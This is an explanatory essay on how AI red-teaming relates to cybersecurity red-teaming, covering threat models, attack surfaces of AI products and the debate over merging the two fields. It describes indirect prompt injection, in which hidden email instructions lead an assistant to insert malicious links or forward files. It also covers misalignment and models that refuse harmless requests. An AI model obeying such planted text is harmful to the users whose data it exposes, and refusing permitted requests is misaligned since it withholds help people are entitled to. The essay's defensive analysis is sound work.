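# Combining AI Red-Teaming with Cybersecurity Practice: Joint Threat Modelling and AI Systems as Attack Surface

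## What red-teaming, threat modelling and attack surface mean

Red-teaming is the practice of having an authorised group imitate an attacker to show defenders where they are weak. Armies used it first, and computer security adopted it in the 1980s. Since the late 2010s, AI companies have used the same term for adversarial testing of AI models and the products built on them. Specialists in the two fields mostly work separately. Cyber red teams attack networks, software, staff and premises, while AI red teams mostly test how a model responds to hostile or awkward input.

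### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began playing the attacker against its classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the practice spread through US government agencies, partly to counter groupthink. The CIA set up a unit named Red Cell, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions.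 Majumdar and colleagues care most about this use of red-teaming to challenge assumptions. They see it as a critical thinking exercise first and a technical test second, and they think AI practitioners have largely lost sight of that.

In computer security, the term *red team* has a more specific meaning. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group with permission to emulate a potential adversary against an organisation's defences. The group's purpose is to improve those defences by showing what a successful attack would do and which protections worked.

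People often confuse this with a penetration test. In the wording that recurs in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors working under set constraints try to get round the security features of a system. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a larger target: the team tries to compromise an organisation's mission or business processes, in realistic conditions, and the result is a judgement on the organisation as well as on its computers. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the passage that ATO Pathways reproduces, adds that the attempt may include deceiving staff by email or telephone, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. So a penetration test of a hospital's booking website would end in a list of flaws in that website. A red team told to steal patient records might ignore the website, ring the help desk and ask for a password reset, and the hospital would also find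 out whether anybody noticed. (The line is blurry in practice. One of NIST's own definitions has penetration testers combining weaknesses across several systems.)

A benchmark, unlike red-teaming, is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare AI models. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account by Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that people had thought of when they wrote it. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, but testers can look for failures that nobody has listed yet and can fit the attack to the product and the setting where people will use it.

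The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) stresses that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but never that there are none. If a team finds nothing, that shows only that those particular people found nothing in the time they had.

### Threat model, trust boundary and attack surface

Before a red team attacks a system, it has to decide which attacker to imitate and what that attacker wants. A threat model describes this attacker, what needs protecting, what the attacker can do, and which paths the attack could take. MDN's *Threat modeling* guide, written for web developers, builds a threat model by answering four questions: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good enough job? It explains the terms using a house burglary, in which the burglar is the threat, an unlocked window is the vulnerability,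 and climbing through the window is the attack.

MDN's *Example threat model* (2026) applies the four questions to a public blog with a login, a comment section, a contact form, and third-party scripts for visitor statistics and a map. The things worth protecting include passwords, login sessions, email addresses and unpublished drafts. A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. The model has two, one between the visitor's browser and the server, and one between the blog's own components and the third-party scripts.

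A visitor to the blog types a comment, and the browser sends it across the first boundary to the server. The server stores the comment and later places it in the page that other readers load. If the comment contains program code and the server passes it on unchanged, that code runs in the other readers' browsers as though it were the blog's own code. Security people call this cross-site scripting. MDN's remedies are to remove harmful code from the comment, to encode the comment so that browsers display it instead of running it, and to restrict which scripts the page may run.

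NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. On the blog, these include the comment section, the login page, the contact form and the outside scripts. Removing the comment section would shrink the attack surface. MDN lists removal as a legitimate response, along with reducing a threat, transferring it to someone else or knowingly accepting it.

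Guides to threat modelling disagree about how much attention to give the attacker. MDN advises developers not to model attackers, because describing them too closely can bias the analysis. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from the consortium that sets web standards, instead begins with the threat actor, whose goals and motives it considers essential to a correct model. A red team can hardly follow MDN's advice, because its job is to play a particular attacker. The W3C draft also defines threats unusually broadly. It asks developers to list everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it, and to consider how it could hurt them. It reserves "harm" for damage to assets such as people. This breadth matters for AI because much of what testers look for is damage to people.

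### The parts of an AI product

A product built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) has many parts, though people often talk about attacking "the AI" as if it were one object. Different people can affect each part. An assistant that summarises a user's email and can send replies might contain the following:

| Part | What it does | Who can affect it |
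|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text in response to text | Whoever supplies the model or its training data |
| System prompt | Gives the developer's standing instructions, ahead of other input | The developer |
| Retrieved documents | Add emails, files or web pages to the input when a request needs them | Anyone who can send the user an email |
| Memory | Carries notes from earlier sessions into later ones | Anyone whose text entered an earlier session |
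| Tools | Search the mailbox, send messages, open web pages | Whoever writes or hosts them |
| Credentials | Give the tools access to the user's accounts | The user and the account administrators |
| Surrounding software | Joins the parts: servers, databases, filters, logs | The developer and the suppliers of each component |

This product first differs from the blog in the third row. A blog's server can store a comment as inert text, separate from its own instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, traces many weaknesses of language-model products to the lack of this separation. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach the model through one channel. The taxonomy compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as if it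 were a command. The two flaws have a similar cause, but SQL injection has proved much easier to fix.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as write text. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task ends, so each result may carry an outsider's text into the model's next decision. An agent that goes wrong may already have sent an email, whereas a person may still be able to ignore a chatbot's bad text. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that agents' greater privileges widen the attack surface and increase the damage a successful attack can do. Security engineers have long called this danger the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using legitimate powers that they themselves lack.

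### The main attacks on AI

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by what the attacker controls, which may be the training data, the queries sent to the model, the documents it processes, or the model itself.

- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Direct prompt injection is text from the product's own user that overrides the developer's instructions, for example to expose the system prompt.
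- Indirect prompt injection places the hostile instructions in an email, web page or document that the model later processes. The attacker is then a third party, and the user is often the victim.
- Data poisoning means tampering with part of the data from which a model learns. Some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed address and change what the page contains.
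- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misjudges it, such as a stop sign with markings that make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign.
- Model extraction uses many carefully chosen queries to work out a model's internal design or its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
- Membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the training data came from patients with one disease, that alone gives away a diagnosis.

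The first three terms overlap, and writers use them loosely. Vassilev and colleagues classify a jailbreak by its purpose, getting past restrictions on output, and prompt injection by its method, mixing untrusted text into a trusted party's instructions, so one message can be both.

Microsoft's team illustrates the indirect kind with an email assistant like the one above. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions. When the assistant summarises the message, it follows the instructions and puts a malicious link in the summary. Depending on the link, the scammer might then steal data or install malware on the user's machine, without having to break into a server.

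### How AI red-teaming came to mean prompting

AI red-teaming once had a more technical meaning. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises in particular for AI-assisted cyber attack and defence, and for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples. Microsoft founded its AI red team the same year, and at first the team looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning model.

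After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could try to make a model misbehave by typing. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models from various companies. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and getting one to reveal a credit card number that the organisers had made up. CSET wrote soon afterwards that the format suggested AI red-teaming was done mainly through prompts, the text a user gives a model. Publicity about expert "red teams" testing OpenAI's GPT-4 had given the same impression. CSET objected that this kind of testing resembles stress-testing software more than breaking into it, and leaves out every AI system that does not take written language as input.

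The narrowing was never complete. Google's 2023 description of its red-teaming included stealing models and planting hidden triggers in them, and Nvidia's covered the whole development process. But the looser sense also has official standing. The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy defines red-teaming for AI as structured testing, "often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws, including unforeseen undesirable behaviour. The word "often" means that a test can count as red-teaming without an imagined attacker, whereas NIST's definition of a cyber red team requires one.

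"AI red teaming" can also mean using AI to carry out attacks in security exercises, even against a network with no AI in it. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of research, notes both senses of the term and focuses on this one.

### Protecting the system and protecting people

Even when people agree that red-teaming means testing AI systems, the tests can have two aims. Security testing aims to protect the AI system, its data and its owner from attackers, while safety testing aims to protect people from what the system does. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify data theft, data manipulation and the capture of login credentials as security issues, and hate speech, content about violence or self-harm, and child abuse material as safety issues. In 2021 their operations focused on application security, but safety testing has since become a growing share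 of their work.

Some of the Microsoft team's safety tests involve no attacker. In one, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm, to see how it would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, repeated each request fifty times, and labelled the results by hand. The team thinks harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user meets it by accident than when an attacker has to work for it. A traditional security test would be unlikely to cover such accidental harm.

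In a case on the other side of the line, the same team jailbroke a language model, connected it to speech software, and showed that the combination could try to talk people into a scam. Here the attacker is the user, and the victim is whoever answers the call. Nobody has stolen anything from the AI system or shut it down. The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks on older, predictive AI by whether they disrupt a system's availability, integrity or privacy, which are similar to the standard goals of computer security. For generative AI, it adds a fourth category, "misuse enablement", to cover such cases.

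Researchers disagree about how much this should affect the way testing is organised. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They reject the view that AI systems and ordinary software differ in kind and that testers should concentrate on the problems peculiar to each. The question is whether AI weaknesses are another class of software weakness, which cyber red teams can handle once they recruit people who understand models, or whether they differ enough in how they arise and whom they hurt to need separate teams and rules.

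## The case for treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming

In a September 2025 position paper, Sinha and colleagues call AI red-teaming "a domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming". Six of the seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon University, three of them at its Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that the US Department of Defense funds. Some of the group had written earlier, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), that it was still unclear what AI red-teaming means and how it relates to conventional red-teaming.

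### Attackers take the weakest path

The argument has three premises. First, an AI product is mostly ordinary software, because a chatbot, a self-driving car or an AI agent contains one or more models inside many layers of conventional code. Second, attackers target whatever is weakest, whether or not it is AI. Third, a red team exists to imitate attackers, which Sinha and colleagues treat as the defining feature of the practice. A team that tests only the model, or everything except the model, is therefore imitating an attacker who ignores some of the ways in, and few attackers probably do that.

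They cite a 2023 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, for the premise about attackers. Computing gradients means using a model's internal mathematics to find a small change to an input that will fool it, a common method in academic research. Microsoft's AI red team reached a similar view from its own work, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list it among their eight lessons.

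Suppose someone wants to steal a company's draft contracts, and the company's staff use an AI assistant that reads their email and files. The thief could send an email with hidden instructions telling the assistant to forward the drafts. They could also steal the password that the assistant's tools use, without manipulating the AI at all. Or they could combine an AI weakness with a conventional security weakness, using hidden instructions to make the assistant request a file from an internal server that accepts all its requests without checking them. Testers who examined only the model would report that it sometimes follows instructions in strangers' emails, while those who examined only the network might report that the server needs stricter checks. Someone has to combine these findings before the company can see how its contracts could leak.

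Sinha and colleagues generalise this point using an idea from dependable-systems engineering. Secure parts can interact in ways that make the whole system insecure, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by putting the right controls around them. Testing the model alone can therefore miss a badly configured server behind a model that resists nearly every injection, or overstate the risk from a model that fails often but cannot reach anything valuable.

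They also expect AI testing to move towards security regardless of what anyone decides. They argue that as developers wrap more software around each model, a weakness in a complex product is increasingly likely to come from how its parts depend on each other rather than from the model alone.

Cyber red-teaming already has methods for threat modelling, rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and large libraries of tools. Sinha and colleagues also think that extending these to cover AI would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again, though they don't estimate the cost of either approach. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* supports the premise that cyber red-teaming is the more developed practice, describing it as relatively mature and well understood, and AI red-teaming as fuzzier.

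Sinha and colleagues would accept either a cyber red team that hires AI specialists or an AI red team that hires security specialists, so their argument does not require cyber teams to absorb AI teams.

### What 168 research papers covered

The main evidence comes from a literature review in an SEI technical report, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025). Six of the report's seven authors also wrote the position paper, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

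The reviewers collected 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. They divided a red-team exercise into its usual stages and recorded which stages the papers in each field mentioned. Four stages never appeared in the AI papers:

- pre-engagement, in which the team and the system's owner agree on goals, scope and rules
- scanning, in which the team looks for machines and services it can reach
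- vulnerability analysis, in which it works out which of the weaknesses it has found are worth attacking
- exploitation of ordinary software.

All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 69 cyber papers did. Sinha and colleagues conclude from this, and from the two fields' separate conferences, resources and researchers, that the communities work mostly independently and that each has what the other lacks.

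Adversa AI, an AI security company, gives more figures from the SEI report in its August 2025 summary, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. According to this summary, 93 of the 99 AI papers covered only direct prompt attacks. About 5 per cent covered the databases a product retrieves documents from, 1 per cent the supply of training data, and none the infrastructure that runs the model. Eight papers reported that the researchers had responsibly disclosed their findings. These figures need some care because the summary elsewhere puts the share of jailbreaking at 85 per cent, and it mixes the counts with sales slogans about how much "value" AI teams miss.

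The clean split between the fields partly reflects how the papers were sorted. Any paper about breaking an AI model is likely to be classed as AI red-teaming, even if career network attackers wrote it, which leaves few such papers in the cyber group. "All 99" and "none of 69" are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The four missing stages are better evidence, because nothing in the definition of AI red-teaming excludes them.

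Even there, the review measures what people publish, which can differ considerably from what they do. An academic who attacks a freely available model on a university computer has no owner to negotiate with and no network to scan. Company teams have both, but they publish less. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on 22 interviews with AI practitioners, notes that red-teaming in industry often takes place in proprietary or confidential settings. It relied on interviews partly because outsiders can rarely watch the work.

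The little that companies have disclosed does not fit the review well. Microsoft's AI red team found an ordinary software flaw in an AI application that processes video, and none of the 99 papers reported an attack of that kind. In a January 2025 post about the team's work, Microsoft complained that many discussions of AI security overlook existing vulnerabilities, and it told AI red teams to watch for both old and new kinds of attack. Microsoft is one large company whose team started in security, so its example cannot show that joint testing is normal, but it does show that an AI red team can do both kinds of work without anyone first reclassifying its field.

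The review is therefore a fair guide to the research literature but a poor one to how companies test their products. Its criticism of researchers still holds, because confidentiality does not stop them from saying in a paper who the imagined attacker is and why that attacker would bother to target the model.

### What each side stands to gain

AI red teams would mainly gain a more realistic idea of the attackers they imitate. A cyber red team usually picks a particular attacker or type of attacker and writes down that attacker's goals, resources and TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the aims at each stage, the methods and the exact steps). It then spends its limited time on the weaknesses this attacker would most likely use. Sinha and colleagues say that AI research often leaves the attacker unstated. Their example is a jailbreak that gets a model to produce forbidden text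 anyone could have found with a web search, so the model fails a test without the attacker gaining anything.

They also object that researchers chase small improvements in the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, without asking what a successful attack would lead to. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives further reasons to distrust this rate, which it describes as the standard measure throughout the literature. The rate can change from one session to the next, and a score for a banking chatbot means little unless the attempts concern banking.

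AI teams also gain mature tools and what Sinha and colleagues call mutual accountability, in which the team and the owner agree in advance on their obligations to each other, including who reports a flaw and who fixes it. As an example of what happens without it, they cite an attack that extracts training data from language models. Milad Nasr and colleagues discovered the attack and told OpenAI, which patched its product, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented that, though it is hard to blame only the researchers, since they did report the flaw to a company that could fix it.

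Cyber red teams would gain knowledge of risks they do not normally handle. Sinha and colleagues arrange these in layers, from the familiar to the unfamiliar, and state what each would demand of a team:

| Layer | Examples | What a red team would need |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional cyber risks | Data theft, supply-chain attacks, denial of service, insiders | An estimate of what the AI assets are worth and of how attackers might use AI |
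| AI-specific technical risks | Prompt injection, leaks of training data, adversarial examples, model extraction | Threat models that include the model, and people who know how to attack one |
| Socio-technical risks | Psychological harm, misuse of openly released models, misalignment | Ways of modelling harm to society, outside experts, and protection for the testers |

The bottom row requires the most from a cyber team. Traditional red-teaming deals mainly with harm to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation. Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists or sociologists to judge whether a chatbot damages its users' mental health, and chemists or virologists to judge whether a model helps people build weapons. Testers who spend their days getting a model to produce disturbing material may need protection from it and help afterwards, as content moderators do.

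Misalignment, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways its developers did not intend, is even stranger in security terms because the software under test becomes the adversary. The closest equivalent in ordinary security is the insider threat, where an employee turns against the employer. A team prepared for all of this does very different work from breaking into networks. Its methods would still come from cyber red-teaming, but it is less clear that the team's psychologist is practising a branch of it.

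### The internet, the cloud and connected devices

Sinha and colleagues argue that cyber red-teaming can expand to cover AI because it has adapted to new technologies before. They cite the spread of the internet, the move to cloud services (renting computers and storage in someone else's data centre) and the arrival of connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. In each case, they say, the field applied its structure to the new technology and also changed to accommodate it.

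The paper covers this history in one sentence and doesn't describe what red teams did differently each time or how long they took to learn it. Even if they adapted eventually, there may have been years of bad security in between. The three precedents also differ from AI. The internet, the cloud and connected devices changed where software ran and who could reach it, but people still wrote the code, and a tester who found a flaw could usually point to the mistake. Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they often cannot explain why it did what it did.

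Self-driving vehicles, which the same paper discusses later, are a better precedent than the cloud. Security specialists had to deal with a physical setting where a successful attack could cause a crash, and they developed virtual simulators to estimate the risk of collision from attacks on the vehicles' communications. The field took on new equipment, new experts and the risk of physical harm to the public, and people still call the work cybersecurity. This is only one example, but it shows the kind of change Sinha and colleagues have in mind.

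The precedents are most persuasive as evidence about organisation. An institution that knows how to set the scope of an attack, keep it legal and report the results still has that knowledge when the target changes. But the history of the cloud provides little evidence about whether the institution's testers can find the weaknesses in a new kind of target.

### One merged team or two that cooperate

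If attackers take the weakest path, somebody should test the whole system, but it doesn't have to be one team. A company could keep its AI testers and its cyber red team separate, give both the same target and the same imagined attacker, and have them exchange findings as they go. That might protect against the thief who wants the draft contracts as well as merging the teams would.

Separate teams can miss an attack that crosses from one team's area into the other's. The AI testers may rate it a minor fault that the assistant follows instructions in strangers' emails, since the text it produces is harmless. The network testers may also rate the server's trust in the assistant as minor, since only the assistant can reach the server. Unless someone is responsible for the complete path, nobody tests whether the two faults together allow the theft. Two teams can avoid this by sharing a threat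 model and a lead, but they are then in effect running a joint exercise, even if they remain separate on paper.

The case for a joint exercise is much stronger than the case for a single profession. Sinha and colleagues do not compare merged teams with cooperating ones, and they report no exercise in which a mixed team found a path that separate teams had missed. Such a comparison, on the same product and with the same number of working hours, would be more informative than another count of papers. They write of "merging" in their abstract, but in their conclusion they call only for closer collaboration and integrated programmes. They also admit that the change will need considerable research and investment.

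A more basic objection is to the premise that red-teaming means imitating an adversary. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on red-teaming done by members of the public, instead classifies AI red-teaming as a discipline within testing, evaluation, validation and verification, which checks that a system works as it should. The paper grants that the discipline borrows techniques from cybersecurity but, judging from existing practice, takes its main aim to be covering the whole "harm surface" of a model or system.

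Whether a test should extend beyond the model depends on its aim. Testers who want to know what a particular attacker would do need to test the rest of the system too. Testing the model alone is sensible, though incomplete, when the aim is to survey the ways it can hurt people. Many of those harms involve no attacker, as when a chatbot answers a grieving user badly, and the weakest-path argument doesn't apply to them.

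### Whether the vulnerabilities differ in kind

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI vulnerabilities are not different in kind from software vulnerabilities, even if AI systems themselves are a different kind of thing from software. They reason that adversaries do not distinguish between an AI problem and a software problem.

This is the weakest step in the paper, because we can learn little about the nature of a flaw from what an attacker cares about. A burglar may not care whether he gets in through a broken window or a faulty lock, but the householder still needs a glazier to fix the window and a locksmith to fix the lock.

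The paper's own description of AI failures also points the other way. It names three properties that distinguish AI systems from traditional software:

- *Domain.* Developers use AI for jobs that ordinary programs do badly, such as recognising objects or translating text, and testers need new tools for these.
- *Emergence.* Models succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict. A failure may go back to particular pieces of data and show itself only much later, in rare conditions. Common software flaws tend to come from a specific, isolated mistake, such as a failure to clean up input or a wrong setting for who may open a file.
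- *Opacity.* When a model fails, it is often hard to say why, because testers can see what goes in and what comes out but understand little of what happens between.

Sinha and colleagues add that many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. They soften each contrast with ordinary software where they can, noting that some ordinary software is also opaque, for example when a tester has the finished program but not its source code, and that security has its own flaws that nobody can fully repair. These examples show that the boundary is blurred, but not that AI and ordinary software are typically alike. The paper's advice assumes that they differ. Sinha and colleagues recommend that cyber teams learn randomised testing and build methods for finding rare failures, because the teams' present techniques would miss some problems.

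The evidence supports the more modest claim that a red team can use the same process for AI flaws and conventional security flaws, even if they differ in kind. In both cases, the team chooses an attacker to imitate, finds a path, demonstrates the damage and tells the owner. AI red-teaming could therefore belong to cyber red-teaming as a specialism with its own training and tools, which is roughly what "domain-specific" suggests. The stronger claim, that the flaws are the same in kind, adds nothing to this case and is easy to dispute.

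### Who else holds the view

Several other bodies want AI testers and security testers to draw on each other's skills, though they differ on which practice belongs within the other. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has a guide that defines generative AI red-teaming as a combination of traditional adversarial testing and AI-specific methods, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, likewise warns evaluators against "reinventing the wheel", but it is referring to software testing in general. Majumdar and colleagues agree that testers should look beyond the model to the whole system, but they want multidisciplinary teams and a wider aim than security.

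*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, offers the closest support from that year, though only for a narrow and demanding case. It calls for specifications for elite red teams that would test AI laboratories against attackers at OC5, the highest of five grades of attacker capability. The methods it lists come from cyber red-teaming and espionage: malicious code, deception of staff, attempts to enter the buildings, and real or simulated human spies. The laboratory's security team would not be told about some exercises, to test whether it notices them. The agenda also warns that traditional red teams may overlook attacks specific to AI, and says the specifications should ensure that each team has expertise in both fields.

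Treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming goes further than cooperation between separate teams, and it seems right for threats such as model theft. Somebody trying to steal a model from a laboratory is an ordinary attacker, with a target, a budget and a choice of routes. The proposal is still a recommendation, with no results from such exercises to support it, and the agenda acknowledges that people with the necessary skill are scarce. It also leaves open whether the same team should test how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager.

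The position paper argues that if AI systems are software systems, there is no need to rebuild cyber institutions for AI. A development at the SEI itself complicates this argument. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* announced that SEI experts had helped develop a new open-source platform for reporting AI flaws and coordinating the response among developers, vendors and government agencies. It says the platform was needed because the AI community had lacked a formal pathway for this work, even though a flaw in one model can reappear in dozens of products built on the same technology. The platform borrows coordinated disclosure from cybersecurity, so it hardly refutes Sinha and colleagues. But SEI experts still helped build something new when the institute already had a well-established disclosure system to extend.

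## The case for keeping AI red-teaming distinct or wider than security

Some critics of merging AI red-teaming with security think AI differs so much from ordinary software that testing it is a separate trade, which people trained to break into networks would do badly. Others do not object to security specialists, but think red-teaming should question a whole project, starting with the decision to build it, and that security is too narrow a field for that. Both groups can point to harms that involve no attacker, which are the hardest cases for the view that AI red-teaming is a branch of security.

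### A test with no attacker

Microsoft's test of a chatbot with users in distress is the clearest case. The user wants help and isn't trying to break anything, the chatbot replies as it normally would, and any harm is to the user's state of mind.

Suppose the company gave the same chatbot to a conventional security team. The team would set its scope by asking what an attacker might want, so it would try to read other people's conversations, steal login credentials or take the service offline. Its members would know networks and code, but few of them could tell whether a reply to a bereaved person was clumsy or dangerous. Security teams also tend to measure success by whether data stayed confidential, accurate and available. A chatbot can encourage a suicidal user without failing on any of those counts, so the team could truthfully report that it had found nothing wrong.

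In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues were writing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines cover the information a tester needs to set up the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harm to the user, graded by severity. The examples are probably the hardest part to write. Testers need them to recognise a risky reply, but not to recognise a security failure such as an unprotected database of patient records.

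Supporters of a merger can cite the same test in their favour. The team that ran it has roots in security, and it uses the same template to record a distressed user as a hacker, with entries for the system, actor, tactics and techniques, weakness and impact. The template does not assume that the actor means harm.

The fit is a little awkward. Under "tactic", the entry for the distressed user includes "defense evasion", which security specialists use for attackers getting round protections, but a grieving person isn't evading anything. The label does no harm in a write-up, but a team that chose its tests from a list of attackers' tactics would be unlikely to think of bereavement. Microsoft's team avoids this by starting from the damage that could occur and working back to how it could happen.

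A team with roots in security can run the test, as long as someone has told it to care about the result. The example is a strong objection to defining success as security alone, but only a weak objection to putting AI testers and security testers in the same team.

### Learned behaviour and disputed harm

According to Sinha and colleagues, those who think AI differs in kind also worry about timing. AI is changing quickly, and forcing its testers into the structures of cybersecurity now could fix the wrong habits in place. (Some of them want separate channels for reporting AI flaws too.)

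Two findings from Microsoft's team are better evidence for the critics' case. One is an ordinary software flaw in a video application, where an outdated component let an attacker upload a specially made file and reach internal resources. Anyone who sends that file to that version should get the same result, and both the cause and roughly how bad the consequences could be are known.

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a harmful reply from a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that the tester may not know how often this prompt, or one like it, would do so, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Nobody can say with much confidence why the model replied that way, so it's hard to guess which other prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

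Interviews with 26 people who ran or took part in red-teaming of generative AI suggest that the difficulties start well before testing (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*). Some said that developers cannot fully know what is in their training data and often have little idea how customers will use the model. One, who trained models, complained that the people who know how to reduce harm work far from the eventual users, while those with the power to reduce it work close to them. A cyber red team normally has an easier start, since it tests a particular organisation with a known business.

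Disagreement about harm is harder to resolve than uncertainty about how often a failure occurs, which testers can measure by repeating the attempt. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and separated risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, from risks they thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private information. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with disputed risks, 19 only with agreed ones, 14 with both and two with neither. Feffer and colleagues thought this put too much effort into behaviour that might be acceptable in some settings. They also pointed out that models trained to avoid disputed content refuse harmless requests, such as a question about buying a can of Coke.

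Feffer and colleagues put writing phishing messages in their agreed category, as something a model should never do. That category is less settled than it appears, because cyber red teams send phishing messages to their clients' staff as part of the job. Feffer and colleagues do acknowledge that the two categories are ends of a spectrum.

Those who want to merge AI red-teaming with security can reply that security has always depended on judgement too. Singh and colleagues make this point themselves, quoting a standard definition of a vulnerability as something that allows a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". For example, whether a nurse commits a breach by opening a particular patient's file depends on what the hospital allows.

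The reply is correct but incomplete, because the cases differ in who gets to decide. A company can usually settle who may read its own sales figures by writing a rule. If it writes a rule about hate speech, the people whom the speech is about have no reason to accept that rule as final. This gives testers a reason to involve outsiders, but it does not make the testing a separate profession.

Julie Peterson, a marketing lead at the AI security vendor TrojAI, makes the bluntest case for separate staff. She wrote on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog in April 2025 that handing AI risks to existing security teams is inadequate and potentially dangerous, partly because the work requires linguistics and psychology. But the team she proposes consists of security professionals who know AI, data scientists trained in secure development, and prompt engineers skilled in manipulation, with no linguists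 or psychologists. It looks a lot like the merged team that Sinha and colleagues want.

A better argument for keeping some of the staff apart is that the work can harm their mental health. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare AI testers with content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder after reviewing violent and abusive material for social media companies. AI testers may also have to think like a harasser or a trafficker to elicit such material. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code, even for a good purpose. They also warn employers not to assume that testers are well because none have used the on-call therapist, since stigma and fear for their jobs keep people away.

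Someone who took a job breaking into networks has not necessarily agreed to do this work, and a merged team might assign it to them anyway. The remedy is to let people choose their work and refuse some of it, which a merged team could do as well as a separate one. Still, unlike most of the other objections, this one is about merging teams.

### Red-teaming as questioning the whole project

Majumdar and colleagues argue that cybersecurity and AI companies have both reduced red-teaming to a contest in which one side tries to break what the other has built. They would prefer people from across an organisation to ask together what they did, or failed to do, that could make a system fail in real use. Managers, lawyers and people who know the setting would take part, starting before anything is built.

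Their proposal has two levels. At the system level, the red team follows the project through seven stages:

| Stage | What the red team would ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI at all? What must the system never do? |
| Design | How might people game it or rely on it too much? Can staff see when it is going wrong? |
| Data | Which groups or rare cases are missing? Could someone tamper with the data or identify people in it? |
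| Development | Could a compromised tool or outside library alter the model? |
| Deployment | If an update or an outside service fails, does part of the system keep working? |
| Maintenance | Are its results getting worse or more biased? Do false alarms hide real ones? |
| Retirement | What happens to the stored data, and to anything that still depends on the system? |

At the model level, testers look for the limits of what the model can do, unusual inputs that expose unexpected behaviour, and risks that would otherwise appear only in use. Majumdar and colleagues draw their methods from an interview study that catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques used by people who attack language models. The system and model teams are supposed to share what they learn. The model team uses the system team's findings about the setting to decide what to test, and a surprising result from the model may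 lead the system team to reconsider the design.

A local council might want an AI system to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. A cyber red team would usually arrive once the system existed, and try to read the claims or tamper with the selection. Model testers might check whether the system picks out some ethnic groups more often than others. The system could pass all these tests and still be a bad idea, so Majumdar and colleagues would also want somebody to ask, before the council spent any money, whether it needed AI for this and what would happen to a family whose payments stopped by mistake.

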